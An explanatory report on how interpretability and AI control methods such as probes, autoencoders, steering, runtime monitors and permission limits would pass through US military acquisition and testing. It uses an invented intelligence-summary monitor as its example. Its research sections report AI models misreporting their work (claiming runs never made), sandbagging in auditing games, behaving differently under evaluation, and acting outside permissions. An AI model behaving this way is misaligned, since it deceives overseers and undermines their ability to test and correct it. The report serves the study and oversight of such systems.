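# How interpretability and control methods would enter military AI acquisition and testing

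## Background: the methods, the buyers and the testers

Interpretability and AI control are two groups of methods in AI safety research. Interpretability methods are used to find out why an AI model behaves as it does, by studying its internal activity or its behaviour. AI control methods keep an AI system within its operator's intent by limiting its actions, monitoring it, and correcting or stopping it. The US military has its own system for deciding what to buy and whether it works, and a laboratory method has to pass through that system before it changes anything a soldier or analyst uses.

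### The methods

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model behaves as it does. They can examine its internals, or run it on different inputs and note when a behaviour appears, and either method may reveal the cause. The model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who holds them can inspect or alter the model. Its internal activity is the further numbers it produces at every step as it works through a sentence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on this activity to detect a particular state or behaviour.

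AI control resembles the way a bank handles a new cashier. The cashier can pay out only up to a set sum, a camera covers the till, a supervisor can reverse a mistaken payment, and the manager can close the till. The bank doesn't need to know why the cashier does anything. For an AI system, the counterpart of the camera is a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the system in use and raises an alarm or intervenes. Interpretability and control methods overlap, because a runtime monitor can take its signal from a probe.

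### Who does what in a purchase

The program manager runs the purchase and answers for its cost and schedule. The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the manager to assemble a test team at the start of the program, pay for the tests, and involve the testers in drafting requirements and contracts. For AI systems, the manager also appoints a "trusted agent" who helps identify the datasets that independent testers need. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program may proceed to its next stage. Titles in this chain are changing. In the Air Force, portfolio acquisition executives are replacing program executive officers, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*.

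The contractor designs and builds the system and tests it along the way. An AI product may involve several companies, since the company that trains the language model often doesn't build the software around it.

Developmental testing is done during design and construction to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. Contractors and government testers both carry out developmental tests, but only the government carries out operational ones, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The contractor's employees may take part in an operational test only in the roles they would have in real missions, such as maintenance.

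Each military service has an operational test agency that plans and runs its operational tests. The Army's is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which also does developmental testing. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force's is the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above these agencies and oversees operational testing independently of the programs. A program on its oversight list may not begin an operational test until DOT&E has approved the test plan. After the test, DOT&E does its own analysis of the data and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. A major program cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has submitted that report.

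The office has much less capacity than it had two years ago. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop every function that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. Its authorised civilian posts went from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which drew on a GAO review. Some posts have since been restored. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the cyber assessment group went from ten posts to five and had nine by January 2026, and that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office has taken all its public reports off its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An AI program is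 therefore less likely than before to come under the office's oversight, and if it does, the public may never learn what the office concluded.

The Pentagon's central AI office, until recently the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), is now the Super Intelligence Office. The test instruction still uses the old title. The Pentagon announced the new name on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a September executive order that requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marks no technical milestone and leaves existing regulations unchanged.

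The office is responsible for issuing guidance and methods for testing AI systems and for helping to develop common test tools, but it does not approve test plans. Its main job is to get AI into use quickly, which makes it an odd place to put test guidance. In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The same under secretary oversees developmental testing. The operational test office is outside that chain of command, which is one reason its shrinking matters for AI in particular.

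### The acquisition pathways

Pentagon purchases follow one of six pathways under a framework that dates from January 2020. The Pentagon last amended the framework in April 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Four of the pathways matter most for weapons and military software, and they differ a good deal in how much testing comes before fielding.

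- Major capability acquisition is for the largest and slowest programs, which took about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability in GAO's 2025 count. Testers assess the design early on, and a full initial operational test must come before full-rate production.
- The middle tier of acquisition is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Testers run an operational demonstration instead of the full initial test, although a product that will go straight into service gets a demonstration of the same standard as the full test.
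- The software acquisition pathway requires a first working version within a year of the program committing its money, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. Operational testers follow the developer's own tests as they happen, and the size of each operational test depends on how critical the release is to the mission.
- Urgent capability acquisition is for needs that the military must meet in under two years. Testing before fielding covers what the decision to deploy requires, and a further assessment follows once the system is in use.

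The pathway also affects who oversees a program. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the operational test office's oversight list in February 2026. A November 2025 memorandum directs the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements for every pathway.

The Pentagon would buy most AI assistants through the software pathway, which it has made the standard route for software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested how well this pathway suits AI by taking two imaginary purchases, one of AI and one of ordinary software, through the planning stage. At each step, they assessed whether the rules gave the program office explicit help, partial help or none. For both purchases, the rules gave good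 support for building in modules and for general cybersecurity. For the AI purchase, direction was weak or missing on how to manage training data, trace which model is in use, decide when to retrain it, and respond as its performance drifts. Guidance on some of these points exists in supplementary documents, but not in the documents a program has to produce.

Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than real programs, so a well-staffed office may do better than their result suggests. Still, the documents have gaps where a probe would need support. Researchers train a probe on one particular model, and if nobody has to record when that model changes, nothing requires them to check whether the probe still works.

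A program that rents access to a hosted language model instead of buying software might fall under a fifth pathway, for services. Testers on that pathway concentrate on cyber survivability and on whether the service works with other systems, so someone would have to check separately whether the model's answers are right.

### Commercial models in military use

The widest access to commercial AI in the US military is through GenAI.mil, a website with generative AI tools for all military, civilian and contract employees. According to a timeline on the CDAO website, the tools are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. In June 2026, the office announced that a policy search tool would move to GenAI.mil, which it called the Pentagon's official enterprise AI platform (CDAO, 2026).

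Secret material stays on separate networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with AI companies that cover the use of commercial models on those networks, though the Pentagon and its vendors have also openly disputed contract terms.

The Maven Smart System is nearer to combat. Palantir, a data analysis company, built it, and the military uses it for command and control, tracking events on the battlefield, combining intelligence and targeting. Pentagon leaders have ordered that it become a program of record, an acquisition program with an approved requirement and its own line in the defense budget. That would normally help an outside laboratory find the right person to talk to. But when Vincent asked in November 2026 who was directing the Maven program, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm a name, and the Super Intelligence Office's website now lists only the office's head and principal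 deputy.

The same fault matters more in some of these settings than in others. A sentence with no basis in the source documents is a nuisance in a draft memo on GenAI.mil, but it could get people killed in an intelligence summary that feeds a targeting decision.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an Army intelligence unit receives several hundred reports a day, more than its analysts can read. A contractor offers an assistant that runs a commercial language model on a classified network and summarises each day's reports on one page. The summaries are fluent and mostly accurate, but occasionally one contains a statement that no report supports. For example, a source wrote that trucks were standing near a bridge, but the summary describes them as crossing it.

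A university laboratory has built a monitor for this fault. It reads the model's internal activity while the model writes and flags statements that the sources do not support, so that an analyst can check them before the summary goes to a commander. The monitor uses an interpretability method to get its signal, and its purpose is control. The Army plans to buy the assistant through the software pathway. To put the monitor into use, the laboratory needs the model's developer, which holds the weights, the contractor, which owns the software around the model, and the Army's program manager, who has the money.

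### Three ways in

A safety method can enter a military program as a tester's instrument, a component of the fielded system, or evidence supplied by the vendor. A different person must approve it in each case, even if the technique is the same.

Suppose Army testers use the monitor as a test instrument, running it over thousands of trial summaries to find unsupported statements faster than human readers could. The analysts who later use the assistant never see the monitor. Under the DOD instruction, the operational test agency must independently verify, validate and accredit any automated test capability that supplies data for an operational evaluation. Accreditation is an official decision that a tool, model or simulation is fit for a specified purpose. The laboratory's own published results would not be enough to meet this requirement.

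When the monitor is used as a component, it becomes a permanent part of the assistant. The laboratory must first persuade the program manager, who has to get the monitor into the requirements and the contract and find the money for it. Testers then evaluate the assistant and the monitor together, with trained users. Even if the monitor did well in the laboratory and catches most errors, it could fail these tests if it raises so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them.

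The vendor might instead run the monitor on its own premises and give the Army only the results, as evidence that the assistant rarely invents things. The service's test readiness review would then consider whether these contractor results qualify for use in the operational evaluation. The test agency writes the scoring criteria beforehand and must re-examine data it has already accepted if later changes to the system may have affected them. This could happen often with a commercial language model, since each new version may put earlier results in doubt.

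Vendor evidence requires the least from the military but also gives it the least information, because the vendor chooses what to run and may choose which results to show. An instrument requires access to the model's internal activity throughout testing, and a component requires it for as long as the assistant is in service. Approval for one use does not cover another, so a test agency that accredits the monitor for scoring trial summaries has not found it fit to warn analysts during an operation. In the invented case, the laboratory wants the monitor inside the assistant, so it has to start with the program manager.

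## What interpretability and control methods can show today

Published research reports good accuracy for several interpretability methods, mostly on test data that resembles their training data. It provides much less evidence about how the methods perform on unfamiliar data or why they work. A laboratory that wants its monitor built into an Army AI assistant will face questions about both.

The methods also differ in what they require from the model's developer, as the last column shows.

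| Method | Input | Output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Internal activity at one layer | A score from 0 to 1 | Internal activity |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity | A short list of active features | Internal activity |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and its answer | A graph of the features behind the answer | Weights |
| Causal intervention | A prompt and a change to the activity | The resulting change in behaviour | Weights |
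| Steering | The same kind of change, made during use | Altered answers | Weights |
| Reading written reasoning | The text a model writes before it answers | A judgement by a person or a second model | The reasoning text |
| Behavioural analysis | Many prompts with small edits | How often a behaviour occurs | Ordinary use |
| Runtime monitor | Activity, text or actions during use | An alarm or a block | Depends on the signal |
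| Permission limit | An action the system attempts | Permission or refusal | The surrounding software |

### Probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe takes the list from one layer, h, and turns it into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products to get w·h, and then adds b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z into a number between 0 and 1. Real lists run to thousands of numbers, but suppose h had only three, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.6. The products add up to 2.6. If b is −1.6, the total is 1.0 and p is 0.73.

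To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples whose correct labels they know, save the model's activity, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. Training changes only the probe, not the model (*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, 2025). Fitting a probe takes very little compute. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) looked for lies in the replies of four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and their largest probe had 30,000 parameters. Labelling the examples usually costs far more than fitting the probe.

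Researchers often score probes by AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random faulty example than to a random sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. The probes scored at least 0.997 on one set of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on the hardest of the four sets. Replacing the formula above with small neural networks changed the results by at most 0.01. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Llama model was right 94% of the time on plain true and false statements.

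The work closest to the invented monitor is *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which used a probe to find passages that their source text did not support. With one mid-sized model, the probe's F1 score on news summaries was 0.98. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of faults that the probe catches, and 1 is perfect. On a set of artificial contradictions, the score was 0.70 with the same model and 0.84 with a larger one. Intelligence reports are terse and full of abbreviations, and they often contradict each other, so the news result is a poor guide to how well the monitor would work on them.

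*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a simpler method in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. The simpler method uses the model's confidence in its output, which requires only the probabilities the model assigns to its words. In every model above 410 million parameters, confidence detected hallucinations better than the probe did, by as much as 0.157 in AUC. These were small models from older families, so the result may not hold for current ones. A laboratory should still run this comparison before it asks a company for access to a model's internals.

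The amount of access needed depends on the task. For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues found that going from word probabilities to the layer nearest the output mattered most, and deeper layers added little. More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie absent from their training data, although using larger probes still helped.

### Training the invented monitor

In the invented example, the laboratory has the assistant summarise several thousand past reports. Analysts mark each statement in the summaries as supported or unsupported, and the laboratory saves the model's activity at the last token of each statement. The laboratory fits w and b on one part of this material, uses another part to choose the layer and the threshold, and holds back a third part for the final test. All statements about one event have to go into the same part, because otherwise the probe could score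 well just by recognising the event.

The monitor flags a statement when p reaches a threshold t. If p is an accurate probability, a flag is worthwhile whenever p times the cost of a missed error exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a needless check. That gives:

t = cost of a needless check / (cost of a needless check + cost of a missed error)

If the Army considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a needless check, t is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The laboratory can't decide by itself how much worse a missed error is, because that depends on what commanders do with the summaries.

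In practice, p is often not an accurate probability. Unsupported statements are rare, so the laboratory would probably train the probe on a set in which half the statements are unsupported, to give it enough examples to learn from. If only 2% of the statements in real summaries are unsupported, a score of 0.5 from this probe corresponds to a real chance of about 2%. The threshold for the probe's score would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.71. The statement in the earlier calculation, which scored 0.73, would narrowly set off the alarm.

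AUC doesn't help with any of this because it measures only how well the probe ranks examples, regardless of threshold. Two probes with the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at the threshold the Army wants.

### Correlation and cause

A probe finds that certain numbers inside the model tend to be high when a statement is unsupported. This is a correlation, and the numbers may be high because of something else that happened to accompany unsupported statements in the training data.

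If most of the unsupported statements the analysts found were about movement, because the model tends to describe parked trucks as moving, the probe could learn to respond to any mention of movement. It would do well on test material from the same collection, but in use it would flag true reports of convoys and miss an invented casualty figure. The laboratory can check for this with matched pairs, in which the same summary sentence appears with two sets of sources and only one set supports it. If the probe's score hardly changes between the two, the probe is tracking something other than support.

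Even when a probe passes, it doesn't show what causes the fault. To find out, someone has to change the suspected activity, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model invents less. A monitor can work without this knowledge, much as a smoke alarm is useful although smoke doesn't start fires. An auditor needs to know the cause for two reasons. First, a correlation can disappear when the reports or the model change, and nobody can predict when. Second, if the vendor claims to have removed the fault by altering something inside the model, that is a claim about a cause, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence for it. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asks universities for testable causal claims for similar reasons.

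### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe can detect only what its trainers have already thought of and labelled. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to overcome this limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity h as a sum of features, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern and nearly all of the amounts f are zero at any time. It learns the patterns by being trained to rebuild h from as few of them as possible. Another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label, such as "mentions of living rooms". Each model needs its own autoencoder, usually one for each layer, and an autoencoder may have a million features. The labels can be wrong, and there is no set of correct labels to check them against.

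In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the raw activity and other probes on autoencoder features. Adding the autoencoder probes to the methods a researcher could choose from made the average result slightly worse when data was plentiful and balanced, and made no meaningful difference when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

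The test on unfamiliar data covered eight of the tasks. The researchers trained each probe normally, then tested it on 300 altered examples. They had changed the language in some and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Plain logistic regression, the formula above, handled these changes better than the autoencoder probe did, contrary to the hope that features with a readable meaning would hold up better when the data changed. Eight tasks is a small sample, and the autoencoders came from one published collection.

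Circuit tracing links features into a graph that runs from the words of the prompt through the model's layers to the answer. The graph suggests a mechanism, which researchers have to confirm by intervening on the features. Each graph covers a single prompt and takes an expert time to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried out these graphs along with autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

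Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested one on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the oracle could retrieve hidden information of this kind. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at each token. These tools are easy to use, which is a risk because their fluent descriptions can be wrong.

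### Interventions and steering

In a causal intervention, researchers alter the model's internal activity while it is running. They can replace part of the activity with activity saved from another prompt, remove one feature, or add a pattern v, so that the activity h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the addition. If the behaviour changes, and adding a random pattern of equal strength does not change it, they have good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour. This requires access to the weights and many repeated runs. A strong intervention can also put the model into a state it never reaches on its own, in which case the result is little evidence of how the model works in normal use.

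Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that represent this recognition and reran its behavioural audits. This led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the passage of the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model's recognition of the test had therefore made its results look somewhat better than they should have.

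Steering turns the same operation into a control by leaving the push on while people use the system. The evidence that it works is mixed. Roy and colleagues pushed each of seven models along the direction their probes had found, away from hallucination. This did not correct hallucinations in any of the models, including those where the probe detected them better than chance. However, *A Single Direction of Truth* reports steering a different family of models with the direction its probe found. A pattern's label also doesn't reliably predict what pushing on it will do. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of an Anthropic assessment from April 2026, pushing a Claude model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common.

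For the invented assistant, this favours a monitor that flags doubtful sentences and leaves an analyst to correct them. A version that tried to steer the model towards the truth would need separate evidence that the steering works, because the probe's accuracy does not show that.

### Written reasoning and a pre-release assessment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it. Reading it is the easiest way to look for a model's motives, and it requires no technical access beyond the text. But the text may leave out what drove the answer. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always write down.

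Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, describes an attempt to fill this gap. Staff started with transcripts that their monitoring had marked as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. A second Claude model used a natural-language autoencoder to search each transcript for places where the internal activity and the written text diverged. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

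One of these cases resembles the invented assistant's fault. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game during a session in which it could not run code, yet it wrote in its notes that one version won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's description of the model's activity at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it wrote out its reasons for and against.

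This use of interpretability before a release found things that a reader of the text alone could have missed. But Anthropic gives no accuracy rate for the descriptions. The transcripts were not a random sample, so the cases can't show how common the behaviour is. An Army tester could learn from them that fabrication sometimes leaves a trace inside a model, but not how often a monitor would catch it.

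Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such descriptions help to explain behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions in tests on two models with agents from three companies. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. When a change did alter behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

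### Behaviour alone

Karvonen and colleagues knew the right answers because they had found them by experiment, without looking inside the model. Their method runs a model 30 times on each of many real prompts, and a second model picks out odd behaviour and suggests a possible cause. The method then tests that suggestion by editing the prompt, rerunning the first model and counting how often the behaviour appears.

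In one case, a model explaining a short program gave the wrong range for the results of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. This test identified the names as a cause of the error. A full investigation of this kind costs about one to two dollars.

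Army testers could do the same with the assistant by changing "near the bridge" to "beside the bridge" in a source report, rerunning the summary 30 times and counting how many of the summaries have the trucks crossing. They wouldn't need the model's weights or its developer's help. This kind of experiment finds the part of the input that triggers the fault, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model, and it covers only the edits the testers thought to try. Karvonen and colleagues trust the counts but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong.

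### Searching for planted behaviour

An auditor's hardest task is to find a fault without knowing what to look for. Researchers study this task by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such an exercise with two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their real ability by underperforming on certain tests. The other team had to find out which. After 160 person-hours it had classified only one of the five models correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

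Probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models, but harmless oddities in normal models also triggered them, and the team found the results hard to validate and trust. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement did not prove concealment. The exercise, with one team of searchers and few models, was too small to give a detection rate, but skilled people with good access still got most of the answers wrong.

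*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents as the searchers, which allowed many more trials. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses each time, and succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, the agents succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and it raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the suspect model. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the suspect model towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

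Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Nobody knows which type a fault in a commercial model would resemble. If a vendor's auditors report that they searched a model and found nothing, the Army should ask how often the same search finds planted faults.

### Runtime monitors and limits on permissions

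A runtime monitor that uses a probe adds almost no computation, while one that uses a second model to read the text adds the computation and delay of running that model.

Commercial developers already run such monitors at scale. In Claude Fable 5.1, classifiers watch for requests in dangerous areas like biology and cyberattack. When a classifier flags a request, the system either ends the conversation or passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, so it accepts that the classifiers block some harmless requests. The replacement model also behaved slightly worse on several measures in Anthropic's own audit. A military buyer who gets these classifiers with the model also gets a safety margin that Anthropic set for the general public.

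Permission limits do not require any knowledge of what goes on inside a model. The software around the model checks each attempted action against a list of permitted actions and blocks any that are not on it. The invented assistant has to read reports and write one page, so a limit could stop it from sending messages or altering files, but not from writing a false sentence. It therefore needs the monitor as well.

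Limits also have to work as designed. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model acted outside its permissions, including some where a permission check was broken. Limits can also make a system too slow to use if the software has to approve every action in advance, so DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a daily summary but not for steering a vehicle.

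### Image recognition and vehicle autonomy

All the accuracy figures in this section come from language models. The closest exception is a pair of further experiments by Goyal and colleagues on about 3,000 small classifiers of numerical data. In one, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive. This result is relevant to evidence that a vendor produces on its own premises, although such small classifiers are very different from commercial products.

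Image recognition systems are usually neural networks too, so testers can train probes and autoencoders on their layers of activity with the same formula and training steps, and can intervene on that activity. Testers can also analyse behaviour by editing the picture instead of the prompt, for instance by removing the shadow next to a vehicle. They would have to measure results such as a probe's accuracy again, because the new system has its own sensors and its own kinds of error. DARPA still lists extending automated explanation to vision, audio and other sensors among its research problems.

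These methods are harder to apply to self-driving vehicles, which may combine several networks with conventional software and may write no reasoning for anyone to read. An analyst would not have time to review an alarm from a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour, so a monitor would have to trigger a safe response by itself, such as slowing down. Permission limits carry over best, because a speed cap or map boundary applies to the vehicle's commands regardless of what software produced them.

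## How university research reaches a military program, and why it often does not

The Pentagon calls it "transition" when a funded military program adopts a research result. Different offices fund the research and the adoption, under different rules and on different calendars. The Pentagon now has a research program for interpretability and AI control, called AI Forge, but money for adoption is much harder to find, and a university laboratory usually can't apply for it.

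### AI Forge

AI Forge began as one line in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The line called for a DARPA-led program to advance interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. DARPA developed the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models.

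In January 2026, a workshop brought together eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems that most needed research. DARPA says the problems were chosen partly because companies neglect them. Military systems have to meet strict certification standards, connect to old equipment and sometimes act faster than people can supervise, and solving these problems brings no quick commercial return. The workshop contributed to a list of 15 challenges, five in each of three areas. Many of them concern agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves.

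| Interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of behaviour and use them to predict it | Build models that notice their own uncertainty and ask for help | Make models resilient to corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that build up over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of a system came from and what has changed | Defend against attackers who learn and adapt |
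| Automate explanations and keep checking them | Contain agents within set permissions | Keep a group of agents working when one is compromised |
| Follow an agent's goals, plans and use of tools | Correct an agent while it is running | Protect models that go on learning in use |
| Judge scientific work done by AI | Design tests that predict performance in the field | Measure robustness credibly enough for certification |

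One of the control challenges addresses the gap Lugo and Davis found in the rules on tracing which model is in use. DARPA wants records that show an official exactly what is running and how it differs from the last version.

The invented monitor could fit the first interpretability challenge or the control challenge on correcting a system while it runs. The laboratory would have to choose one, because a university may submit only one proposal in each round, on one challenge. It would also have to persuade its university to choose the monitor over proposals from every other group on campus.

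### Terms and first awards

GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, describes the procedure on its page *About AI Forge*. A university sends a five-page abstract to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the competition. Riverside passes the abstracts to a governing council, which invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The project lasts 12 months, and at the end the team demonstrates its results to the council.

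In the first round, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, had given a range of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, so this limit was at the lower end. If a university adds 50% for overhead to its direct costs, $1 million remains for the work itself. This would pay for part of a professor's time, a few postdocs and students, and perhaps one software engineer. Teams request cloud computing and model credits separately, on top of the $1.5 million.

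Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and the lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on it. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. All the work must qualify as fundamental research, which in federal policy means basic or applied research that the team can publish freely.

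A laboratory can't publish freely from classified intelligence reports, so it would have to develop the monitor on public or invented documents. Training it on the Army's own reports, with analysts marking the unsupported statements, would be a separate job after the project, and someone else would have to pay for it.

It is unclear whether DARPA and its partners have made the first awards. The first round had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. At about that time, the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Before 23 October, when the next schedule was due, GovSignals posted an agenda for a second round, with nine challenges in four areas, but no list of winners from the first. Riverside may have signed subcontracts since then, or signed them without announcing it.

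At a pitch day on AI and biotechnology in December 2024, DARPA chose 42 projects from 77 presenters and showed that it could sign agreements the same day, according to its *same day awards*. DARPA has also spent more than $2 billion on AI research since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. So neither slow contracts nor a shortage of research money explains why so much of this research never reaches a military user.

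### Readiness levels and kinds of money

NASA devised technology readiness levels to rate how mature a technology is, and the Pentagon uses the same scale, from 1 to 9. The Pentagon's research and development budget also has numbered categories, written 6.1, 6.2 and so on. Higher budget categories roughly correspond to higher readiness levels.

| Readiness level | What the team must show | Usual source of money | The invented monitor at this stage |
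|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The principle, then a first laboratory proof | Basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) | A probe finds unsupported statements in news summaries |
| 4 to 5 | The parts work together in a laboratory, then in realistic surroundings | Applied research (6.2), advanced technology development (6.3) | The monitor runs beside the model on invented intelligence reports |
| 6 to 7 | A prototype works in realistic surroundings, then in operational ones | Advanced technology development (6.3), prototypes (6.4) | The monitor runs inside the assistant, first on a test network and then with an Army unit |
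| 8 to 9 | The finished system passes its tests, then works on real missions | System development (6.5), procurement, operation and maintenance | Analysts use the monitor every day |

A one-year AI Forge project could probably take the monitor to level 4, or to level 5 if the invented reports are realistic. GAO advises weapons programs to wait for level 7 before they start product development. The software pathway is less strict, but an Army program manager who adopts a level 4 monitor still has to pay to turn a laboratory demonstration into a tool that works on a classified network.

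The technology readiness scale suits engines and radars better than it suits probes. An engine that reaches level 7 stays there unless someone redesigns it, but the laboratory has to retrain and recheck a probe whenever the developer releases a new version of the model. A probe might reach level 6 in March and be back at level 4 in June without any change to its code.

DARPA's research money falls into the first three categories, and the later ones belong mostly to the military services and their programs. Congress provides each kind of money for a stated purpose, and officials may not spend it on another. Procurement money can't pay for research, and operation and maintenance money can't normally pay for a major new capability. The Pentagon usually has one year to commit operation and maintenance money before it expires, two years for research money and three for most procurement money.

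These divisions make little sense for software, which developers keep changing for as long as people use it. In fiscal year 2021 Congress therefore began a pilot budget category for selected software programs, budget activity 8, in which the same money can pay for development, purchase and upkeep. If the assistant were in this pilot, its manager could pay for the monitor at any stage without having to classify the work as one of the three.

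### Where projects stop

People in defense acquisition call the gap between research and procurement the valley of death. A project can succeed technically and still end there, often because the military has no approved requirement for what the laboratory has built. A requirement is an official statement of what a system must do, and a program manager spends money to meet it. Suppose the assistant is required only to produce accurate summaries. The contractor can argue that the summaries are already accurate enough, and the manager then has no grounds to pay for a monitor. If the assistant were required to flag statements its sources don't support, the monitor would be an obvious way to comply.

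Other projects attract interest from officials but have no program to adopt them. An intelligence officer might see a demonstration and write a letter of support, but the officer has no budget for software and will probably move to another post within two or three years. The laboratory needs a particular program with a schedule, a contractor and a place in the design where the monitor can go. Without one, the laboratory has to persuade each new official from the beginning.

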